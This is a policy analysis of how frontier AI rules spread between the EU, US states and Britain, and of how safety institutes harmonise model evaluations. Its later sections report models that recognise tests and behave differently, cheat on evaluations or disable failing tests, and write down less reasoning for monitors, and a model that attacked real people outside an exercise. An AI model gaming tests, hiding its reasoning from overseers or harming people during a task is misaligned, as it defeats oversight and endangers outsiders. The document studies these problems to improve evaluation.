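A country chooses lax rules when the gain it expects to take from its neighbour (b) exceeds the harm it expects to suffer itself (h). It does not count the harm it does to the neighbour. If the true harm is 4 but both governments believe it is 2, they choose lax rules by mistake, and evidence that corrects the belief is enough to change the policy. Supplying such evidence is the main way an institute like AISI can help. Both governments have to find the evidence credible, because if only one believes it, that country will choose strict rules and its neighbour will undercut them. An institute that reported only large harms would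 soon lose credibility, so it also has to report when a danger turns out to be small.

Something like this happened in Washington in 2026, when new evidence changed US policy but did not lead to a binding rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments, describes how the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Although committed to deregulation, the administration began to consider making developers prove such models safe before release. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

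Europe provides an example of the gain b. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to weaken some provisions of the AI Act and delay others, after businesses and policymakers complained that the law made European companies less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports one interpretation that the EU gave in to lobbying by large technology companies, and another that it was trying to protect citizens without driving developers away.

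The postponed restrictions cover risky applications, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule in August. Perhaps officials think h is larger for frontier models. A less flattering explanation is that European companies had less reason to complain about the duties on general-purpose models, because most frontier developers are American.

The model leaves out much about real countries, which differ in size, choose among many degrees of strictness and can respond to each other over time. In the model, strict rules cost nothing and always work. There is also no third country that could release an open-weight AI model that harms both players whatever rules they choose.

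It also assumes that governments know h. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to invest enough between them to prevent a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, or what crossing it would do, investment collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha argues that AI developers and governments are in a similar position, and proposes a public register where they would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. This suggests that a vague warning from an institute may achieve little, and that governments also need to know what others would do about a bad result.

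### The Brussels effect

Market pressure can remove countries' incentive to undercut each other's rules. If companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, a country with laxer rules attracts no extra business, so b falls towards zero and strict rules become the better choice even when h is small.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this process its name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU was exporting its rules to the rest of the world without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. In the "de facto" form of the effect, companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere. In the "de jure" form, foreign governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply with the EU's rules lobby for them. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions that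 a jurisdiction must meet:

- a consumer market so large that global companies cannot afford to leave it;
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to make rules count;
- the political will to make the rules strict;
- inelastic targets, which cannot move away from the regulator (consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave);
- non-divisibility, meaning that a company finds it impossible or unprofitable to behave one way in the strict market and another way elsewhere.

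For frontier AI, the EU clearly meets the first condition. It has shown more will to regulate than any other Western government, though the May amendments suggest that will has limits. Its capacity to regulate is less certain, because the Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since August. European users are an inelastic target, but a developer can make them wait for a product, and the Act exempts most research done before a model goes on sale.

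Duties differ in how divisible they are, meaning how easily a developer can comply in one market alone. A developer trains a model once and can test it for dangerous capabilities once. To make a separate European model, it would have to change the design early and maintain two versions, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call "early forking". If European rules lead a developer to train a model differently or protect its parameters better, customers everywhere benefit. Filters, features and launch dates are more divisible because a company can change them by country at little cost. Paperwork is also divisible because a report to the AI Office need not go to any other government.

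Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before the EU AI Act contained any rules for frontier models. They forecast that parts of the Act would probably spread abroad, both through companies' practices and through foreign laws. They thought a similar "Washington effect" was unlikely because the United States would not regulate more strictly than the EU, and Congress has not done so. They also said that Californian rules might shape federal ones, but did not foresee how much American states would copy from each other.

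### One policy worldwide, or a later launch in Europe

The best evidence that companies apply a European rule everywhere comes from the marking of AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark such content in a form that software can detect. Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, and its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, states that the marks will apply wherever it offers its Claude models, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic applies the text watermark at the level of the model, so leaving it out for non-European users would take extra work. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026).

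The watermark is an easy case for the Brussels effect. Readers cannot see it, and Anthropic says it doesn't affect quality, so the company gives up nothing by using it in Texas. A duty that made the product slower or less useful would give developers a stronger reason to build a separate European version. The detection tool is less widely available than the watermark. It is in a private preview for organisations that the EU code requires Anthropic to serve, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and for businesses with their own duties under the Act.

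Developers also seem to write one safety plan for several governments. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a single Frontier Compliance Framework that serves California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company keeps a separate voluntary policy for what it considers best practice. Using one framework saves work, as the cost formula predicts, but keeping the more ambitious promises in a separate policy may exempt them from a law that penalises companies for departing from their official plan.

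Elsewhere the AI Act has had less visible effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still used the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act. However, privacy policies are unlikely to cover duties about catastrophic risk, and the study came out before the Commission could enforce those duties.

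Companies sometimes comply with local rules by not launching a product. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% were late or never arrived in the EU, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. Regulation appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of late or missing releases. The regulation was usually data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data.

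These figures do not show that frontier safety rules keep models out of Europe. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data end before enforcement of the Act began. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. GovAI had to infer the causes of delays from public sources, and companies may blame regulators for delays caused by unfinished products.

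In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, says policymakers should take such delays into account when designing AI rules. That seems fair, but the study measured only the downside of regulation. By contrast, in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb argue that developers should make products that protect their users' safety and privacy.

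The EU had more delays than the UK, even though their data protection laws are nearly the same. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Countries with matching laws can therefore still get different results, and a regulator can prevent some delays by publishing clear guidance early, without weakening the law.

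### How California's law reached New York and Illinois

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites Peru as one that has, and reports similar laws in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. American states have been much quicker to copy California's rules.

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with California's exact wording. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in before she signed the bill that December. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

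Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Besides the yearly audit, Illinois added an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers inside the company. DWT considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and across the country.

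The companies helped bring this about. In a Politico interview that the advocacy group Encode reposted, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI was trying to get big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress. He calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, contrasts it with Anthropic's approach, in which each state's law can go further than the last. Both companies supported the Illinois law, so the two strategies do not always conflict.

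New York's bill is good evidence for the objection that common rules settle at the weakest level. CSIS notes that the bill lost its compulsory outside evaluations and whistleblower protection as it was revised. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. CSIS describes the measures common to most frontier AI laws and commitments as a minimum that everyone involved could accept. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared revived the requirement.

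However, copying has also made some rules stricter. California lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 while drafting SB 53, and New York adopted the lower figure. Illinois started from the same text and added the audit that the other two states had dropped. A common text makes additions like this cheaper for developers, since one that already complies in California pays only for the new part. The danger is greater when the common rule is also a maximum, as it would be under a weak federal law that overrode the states. Even without California's text to copy, New York might not have enacted its own stricter bill, because Governor Hochul could have vetoed it.

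Another objection is that early rules may be wrong, and copying them spreads their mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. New York and Illinois had already copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so three legislatures may now have to correct it. The EU wrote its own, broader rules, which gave the Commission at least an arguable basis for questioning the companies.

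Almada and Radu (2024) make a similar criticism of the EU in *The Brussels Side-Effect*. According to Crum's summary in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), they argue that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety, and that countries copying the Act would inherit this weakness.

These are strong reasons not to fix a common definition or limit too early, but weaker reasons to avoid common reporting forms and test methods, which help governments find out where a definition fails. Singer and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend California's approach for this reason, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with transparency. Corrections can also spread by imitation. After the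 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, and an amendment would give New York and Illinois a text to copy.

Crum makes a more positive case for diversity. He expects the AI Act to be one approach among several. Political scientists call this experimentalist governance, in which independent governments try different policies, watch each other's results and copy what works. He thinks this approach suits AI because its risks are so uncertain. Privacy regulators could build on long-established law, whereas nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. Crum also doubts that the market for AI will be as concentrated as the internet economy, which would weaken the Brussels effect. He may be right about AI applications, but CSIS finds that only a handful of companies can keep developing frontier models.

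That concentration also limits what governments can learn from their differences. From 2028, Illinois will require audits and California won't, but the same companies operate in both states with the same models. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to improve its safeguards, Californians benefit too, so governments can't measure the audit's effect by comparing the two states. Other governments can still learn how much audits cost and what auditors find. They need shared definitions and records to compare those findings with their own, so experimentation works better with some interoperability.

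### What Britain can spread without a large market

The UK fails most of Bradford's conditions. It has about 70 million people against the EU's 450 million, so a developer would lose much less by launching late in the UK. British users are as inelastic a target as European ones, but ministers have not yet shown the will to pass binding rules for frontier models. AISI can currently only ask developers for a test before release. If Britain could require one, non-divisibility would help, because a model made safer for the British market would be safer everywhere.

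A strict British law could also delay access to new models. GovAI found that the UK has never had to wait for the model ranked most capable at the time, but some companies might make British customers wait if Britain demanded much more than the EU or California. If Britain copied requirements that developers already meet elsewhere, the added cost would be small and a delay unlikely. Britain also gets some benefits from foreign rules without passing any law. The marks on Claude's text reach British readers, and anyone in Britain can read the safety plans that California makes developers publish. These benefits make legislation look less urgent to ministers.

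AISI's technical expertise gives the UK part of what Bradford calls regulatory capacity. Expertise without legal powers won't produce a de facto Brussels effect, but it can influence the rules other governments write. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that governments adopt foreign rules partly because they expect them to be high quality, and a foreign government can judge a definition or a test on its merits regardless of the size of the market it comes from.

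CSIS's account of how the existing rules became similar supports this. It attributes the similarity to "coevolution", in which many of the same experts, companies and campaigners worked on several sets of rules at once, rather than to a Brussels effect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another group and co-wrote the report that shaped California's approach. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked after the threshold had already spread.

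AISI's staff can take part in this kind of exchange without an Act of Parliament. A good starting point would be the definition of a reportable incident, given the gap in California's. AISI could draft a definition that covers an agent escaping from a test and attacking outside systems even when nobody is hurt, and publish evidence on how often this happens. It could not make anyone adopt the definition. In New York, industry pressure and the governor's preference for California's wording outweighed the bill the legislature had passed, and a British draft would face the same pressures without the backing of a British vote.

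## Shared methods for testing models

To apply a limit on what a model can do, a government needs the model to be tested, and two competent teams can get different scores for the same model. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on the same school maths problems, and their first scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If all three countries had set a legal limit of 92%, the model would have exceeded it in Britain and the United States but not in Singapore.

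### One evaluation from question to report

Suppose two institutes, North and South, want to know how much a new model would help a hacker. They first have to turn this worry into a question that a test can answer. North asks whether the model can break into a computer system by itself, and it can fully automate that test. South asks whether the model helps an inexperienced person break in, so it needs a trial with volunteers, like country C in the biological example. Their results will not be comparable however they design the rest of their tests, so assume South adopts North's question.

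Next, the testers choose tasks, which might include a practice server with a known weakness and a hidden code for the model to find. If the tasks are too easy, every strong model gets nearly full marks. If the tasks are already on the internet, the model may have learned the solutions in training.

The institutes then decide which tools to give the model, such as a command line or internet access, what written instructions it gets, how much text it can produce, and whether to switch off its safeguards. If only North switches them off, South will count refusals as failures, and South's score will partly reflect the safeguards rather than the model's skill. The hosting company can also matter, because two hosts may run the same model with different limits on input length.

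The number of attempts can change the result dramatically. If the model has a probability p of solving a task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.3, the model has a 30% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The ten-attempt figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the one-attempt figure matters more if a single failure would set off an alarm.

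Scoring is simple when the model has to find a hidden code, because a program can check the answer. If the task is to write an attack plan, a person or another AI model has to grade it against written criteria, and two graders may disagree.

Finally, each institute writes a report. A score of 60% is of little use to another government unless the report also gives the number of tasks and attempts, the settings, the exact version of the model and the margin of error. Publishing everything would give the tasks to attackers and to the developers of future models. The Canadian institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold material such as biological datasets and new ways around safeguards.

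### How much of a gap is chance

Now suppose that North and South make all these choices in the same way, and each draws its own 50 tasks from the same large pool. The model solves 30 of North's tasks and 36 of South's, which is 60% and 72%. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.094

The 12-point gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets of tasks, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real.

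Under a law that banned any model scoring above 65%, the model would still be allowed on North's result and banned on South's. The range within two standard errors of the score is roughly 46% to 74% for North and 60% to 84% for South. Both ranges include 65%, so neither institute has established whether the model exceeds the limit.

The law could avoid this by stating who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the true rate is below 65%, the model fails in both countries, because the whole range has to be below the limit. If the regulator must show that the rate is above 65%, the model passes in both. Two governments with the same limit but different burdens of proof would still reach opposite decisions, so they need to harmonise the burden of proof as well as the limit.

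Larger tests can detect smaller gaps, but the number of tasks needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. A 12-point gap reaches two standard errors with a little over 120 tasks at each institute, while a five-point gap needs more than 700.

The calculation also assumes that the two runs are independent. If North and South had used the same 50 tasks, they could compare the results task by task. Suppose the model solved the same 30 tasks in both runs and another six only in South's. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The totals are the same as before, but the task-by-task results suggest a real difference in how the institutes ran the test. A report that lists results by task is therefore more useful to a foreign government than one that gives only the total.

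### The Network and its joint exercises

The Network is the main forum for settling these choices between countries. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China and India are not members.

The Network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator then, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the role involves leading the work on shared guidance. AISI can therefore influence that guidance, though no member has to follow it.

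The Network has published three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Led by** | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); UK (cyber) |
| **Models** | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two anonymised models in each part, with two more as judges in Singapore's |
| **Languages** | Fourteen, including English, Swahili and Yoruba | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
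| **Tasks** | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual benchmark | Prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; two cyber benchmarks | About 1,500 agent tasks on data leaks and fraud; two cyber benchmarks |

In the first exercise, Singapore initially measured 89.9% on the maths problems, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The British and American teams gave margins of error of only about half a point, so chance did not explain the gap, and using more problems would not have removed it. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how long that text could be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

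The reading test produced a different kind of gap. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American score was closer to the model's best performance. A government worried about misuse would probably want that figure, since a determined attacker will also improve the instructions. The model also did better in English than in any other language, though the examples that showed it how to reason were all in English.

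For the second exercise, members created 6,000 translated prompts and had an AI model grade the responses. People who knew each language then checked the grades. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), they found errors in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. They also found that there was room for disagreement within a single language, even with detailed guides. An institute that works only in English would miss some of these errors, so a network has an advantage here over even a rich national institute.

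The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools and carry out several steps on their own. Every member except the United States took part. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, but that exercise used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

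In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed, so a single fixed setting can favour one developer's model. Raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that a low limit could still hide the abilities of a stronger model.

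The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran these tests itself. The AI Office is the regulator that can now demand access to a model, so methods it has tried with AISI could be used in European enforcement without Britain passing a law.

These exercises examined methods, and the organisers of the second said its results did not indicate whether a model was safe to release. The first two used open-weight models, so no developer could refuse access. They provide good evidence that institutes can align their scores when engineers exchange code and logs. A government that receives only a published score from abroad is in a much weaker position.

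### The July 2026 best-practice document

In February 2026 AISI listed eight points on which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed, such as setting clear objectives, making tests repeatable and considering different languages. The members had not agreed on how flexible a template for reports should be. Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is much more specific than the February list. It appeared in July, when the members met in Seoul.

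Its most useful rule for harmonisation is that testers should always score answers in the same way, but can vary the instructions and settings between models when the aim is to find out what each one can do at its best. Instructions that work well for one model may work badly for another. The rule would allow the American approach to the reading test, as long as the report explained it.

Testers who adjust the instructions may tune them to the same questions they later report on. The Network therefore advises splitting the tasks into separate groups: two to five for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning methods and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

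With North's 50 tasks, this would leave only 10 to 15 tasks for the result, and the standard error of a score near 65% would be 12 to 15 percentage points. A test that small could not support a legal limit. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more than the share, but institutes with small private test sets will often have to choose between good tuning and a precise score.

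Much of the other advice addresses problems that arose in the exercises. Evaluators should run several trials of each task, check AI judges against human ones and report uncertainty. They should keep full logs, including the model version, host and settings. They should also read transcripts to look for cheating, since a model may search for the answers online or disable a test it is failing.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. Frontier safety rules depend heavily on these tests. AISI's search for universal jailbreaks and the trial with novices in the earlier biological example both fall outside the guidance. The Network says that many of the same practices apply to agents, which it plans to cover next. The guidance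 also leaves out how to interpret results, so it gives governments neither a limit nor advice on setting one.

Starting with the easier tests was probably sensible, because ten members could agree on them and outside evaluators usually begin with them. The document could already help with European compliance. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. Its advice on logs, settings and realistic tasks gives evaluators practical ways to meet those requirements.

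The Network built the document most directly on draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST. British influence is also visible, as the document refers readers to AISI's protocol for the three-way split. Turning any of this into a formal technical standard would require a separate process.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

AISI has probably spread its methods more through software than through guidance. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Inspect sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, scores the results and records every step. If North writes its hacking test in Inspect, South can run the same code on another model and get logs in the same format. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, AISI started the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute.

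In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and software around a test. Its five parts cover:

- running evaluations;
- isolating dangerous code;
- managing connections to the companies that supply models;
- giving researchers computers and data;
- hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

A new institute could copy the whole arrangement or only the part it lacks. This could save a small country a good deal of work, though it would still have to pay for staff and computing.

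The best evidence of Inspect's adoption is that organisations with other options chose it. AISI reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. The evaluation organisation METR has built its own cloud platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code. AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect. It doesn't name them, but several national institutes worked with Inspect in the joint exercises.

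These facts come mostly from AISI and from people involved with the tool, but they are specific enough to show that professional testers use Inspect widely. They do not show that any regulator has relied on an Inspect result to restrict a model. Regulators could begin to do so through the outside evaluators that the EU's Code asks for. If those evaluators already use Inspect, regulators will receive evidence in a common format even though no law mentions the tool.

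If a government closed AISI, others could maintain Inspect because its code is open. Allaire, who created Inspect, also founded Meridian Labs, which already makes several add-ons for it.

### Shared conclusions or shared errors

The second joint exercise saved time because the cyber testers agreed at the start on Inspect and on their instructions. In the first exercise, the teams had to work out afterwards why their scores differed. But they looked for a fault in the maths test only because of that difference. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have got the same wrong score and taken the match as confirmation.

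The third exercise shows how large such an error could be. In the cyber part, the two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks that they failed. At the upper figure, eight of the 20 tasks that the model failed in North would have involved a fault. If the model would otherwise have solved four of them, its true score was 68% rather than 60%, above the 65% limit. Another institute running the same code on the same test computers would probably repeat the error.

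A lenient AI judge causes the same problem, since every institute that uses it will overestimate how safe models are. The Network advises testers to compare their results with the developer's and to investigate large differences. This check works well only if the developer used different code.

The risk is not a strong reason for each institute to write its own software, because separate programs have errors too, and nobody can quickly find the cause of a disagreement when everything differs. With open code, more people can look for faults. It would be better to share the main tool and repeat a sample of important tests with a second tool and human graders. Singapore's Moonshot could be the second tool, as the first exercise used both programs. Repeating tests would cost money, so it makes most sense when a result is close to a limit or would stop a release.

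### Models that suspect a test

Shared testing methods assume that a model behaves roughly the same way in a test as in use. Many recent models can recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

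Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that it comes from a different measure. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted only the cases in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a choice. The comparable figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. There is no shared measure of test awareness, so a reader who saw only the two headline figures might think that AISI and Anthropic disagreed. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic did not report how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which another institute would need to know.

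A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Still, if two institutes ran the same test and only one included that line, their results could fall on opposite sides of a 20% legal limit, and running more trials would not remove the difference.

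*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for the better when the stated purpose was right and for the worse when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's extra line also revealed what the benchmark measured. Either way, a regulator cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

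Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Shared tools could increase test awareness, since a model trained on public code and published transcripts may learn to recognise Inspect tasks. Institutes can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private and varying the wording without changing the scoring.

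The Network asks evaluators to report when a model says it thinks it is being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. This warning is becoming more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected. A model that rarely says it suspects a test may therefore just be writing down less of its reasoning.

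Testers also should not dismiss a model's bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation wasn't real. During one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model.

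Institutes could run the same tasks with and without an explicit statement of what the test measures, and publish both scores. They could then see whether a disagreement came from the wording. Running both versions would roughly double the cost of a test, and a law with a single limit would have to specify which score counts.

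## From good practice to formal technical standards

The Network's guidance on automated tests is not binding and would be hard to cite in a law. A regulator would need to know which version counts, who may change it, and whether a company that follows it has done enough to comply. Standards bodies have procedures for finalising and revising a text, and some laws, especially the EU's, specify what a company gains by following a standard.

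### Who decides, and how long it takes

Suppose AISI and two developers work out a good way to record what an agent did after breaking out of a test. Their method would normally pass through the steps below before a law relied on it. ISO and IEC, the international bodies with a joint committee on AI, handle the third, fourth and fifth steps.

| Step | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Published practice | The company or institute that writes it | Weeks or months |
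| Industry adoption | Each company for itself | A year or more |
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote; four or five must also promise experts | About 3 months |
| Draft | A working group of experts, by consensus | 1 to 2 years |
| Agreed standard | National standards bodies: two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 5 months of voting, plus revisions |
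| Legal reference | A legislature, ministry or regulator | Months or years |

ISO's default timetable allows three years from an approved proposal to publication. Each country has one vote, so Britain's counts for as much as China's or America's. BSI, the British national standards body, casts Britain's vote, but AISI can send experts to BSI's committee and to the international working groups, which settle most of the wording before any country votes. A working group reaches consensus when no important party maintains a serious objection, so a determined minority can hold up a draft for months.

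### Safety plans reached the law by a shorter route

The safety plans that the EU and California now ask for never went through a standards body. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described how Britain had encouraged other companies to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write a plan, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. By then the EU was asking signatories of its Code for a plan, and a few weeks later SB 53 made plans compulsory for large developers in California.

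The whole process took a little over two years. AISI contributed *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, in which Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought a plan should say about assessing risks, reducing them and governing the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started its own series of reports on putting the plans into practice.

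Lawmakers could move quickly because they borrowed only the idea of a written plan and left companies to choose their own tests and limits. A law that named a particular test would need the kind of detail that caused problems in the first joint exercise, such as how long an answer may be. A standards committee is better placed than a legislature to write those details and keep revising them.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's plan to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's plan was a response to this law and also cites the EU Code. OpenAI promises in the plan to draw on national and international risk standards as they develop. A guide that AISI wrote with developers could acquire some legal weight in California without another vote there, if enough companies adopted it to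 count as a consensus. That weight would be limited, because developers would have to explain their approach to the guide but would not have to follow it.

### AISI's October 2026 paper

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the institute's plan for this work. Three weeks earlier, the Prime Minister had told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The paper gives AISI a central part in keeping that promise.

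According to the paper, AI capabilities have grown faster than several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Testing just before release comes too late for these risks, as the Hugging Face incident showed. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has been testing whether frontier companies' internal monitoring systems withstand attack.

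AISI calls for new technical practices and controls during development. It wants to establish them with developers, governments and other technical bodies, drawing on its three years of testing, and says they could later inform formal standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This position gives up no legal power, but it probably reassures the companies whose consent AISI needs for testing. Without a mandate, however, a developer can help write a practice and then decline to follow it because it slows down training.

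One of the partners AISI names is CAISI, which the US government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Four days after AISI's paper, the centre and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices, which are an example of guidance on development. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It broadly recommends that companies give agents only the access a task needs, monitor them, keep the evidence, be able to stop them, and check that containment works before restarting. It also recommends that companies report incidents to the people affected, the government and the public.

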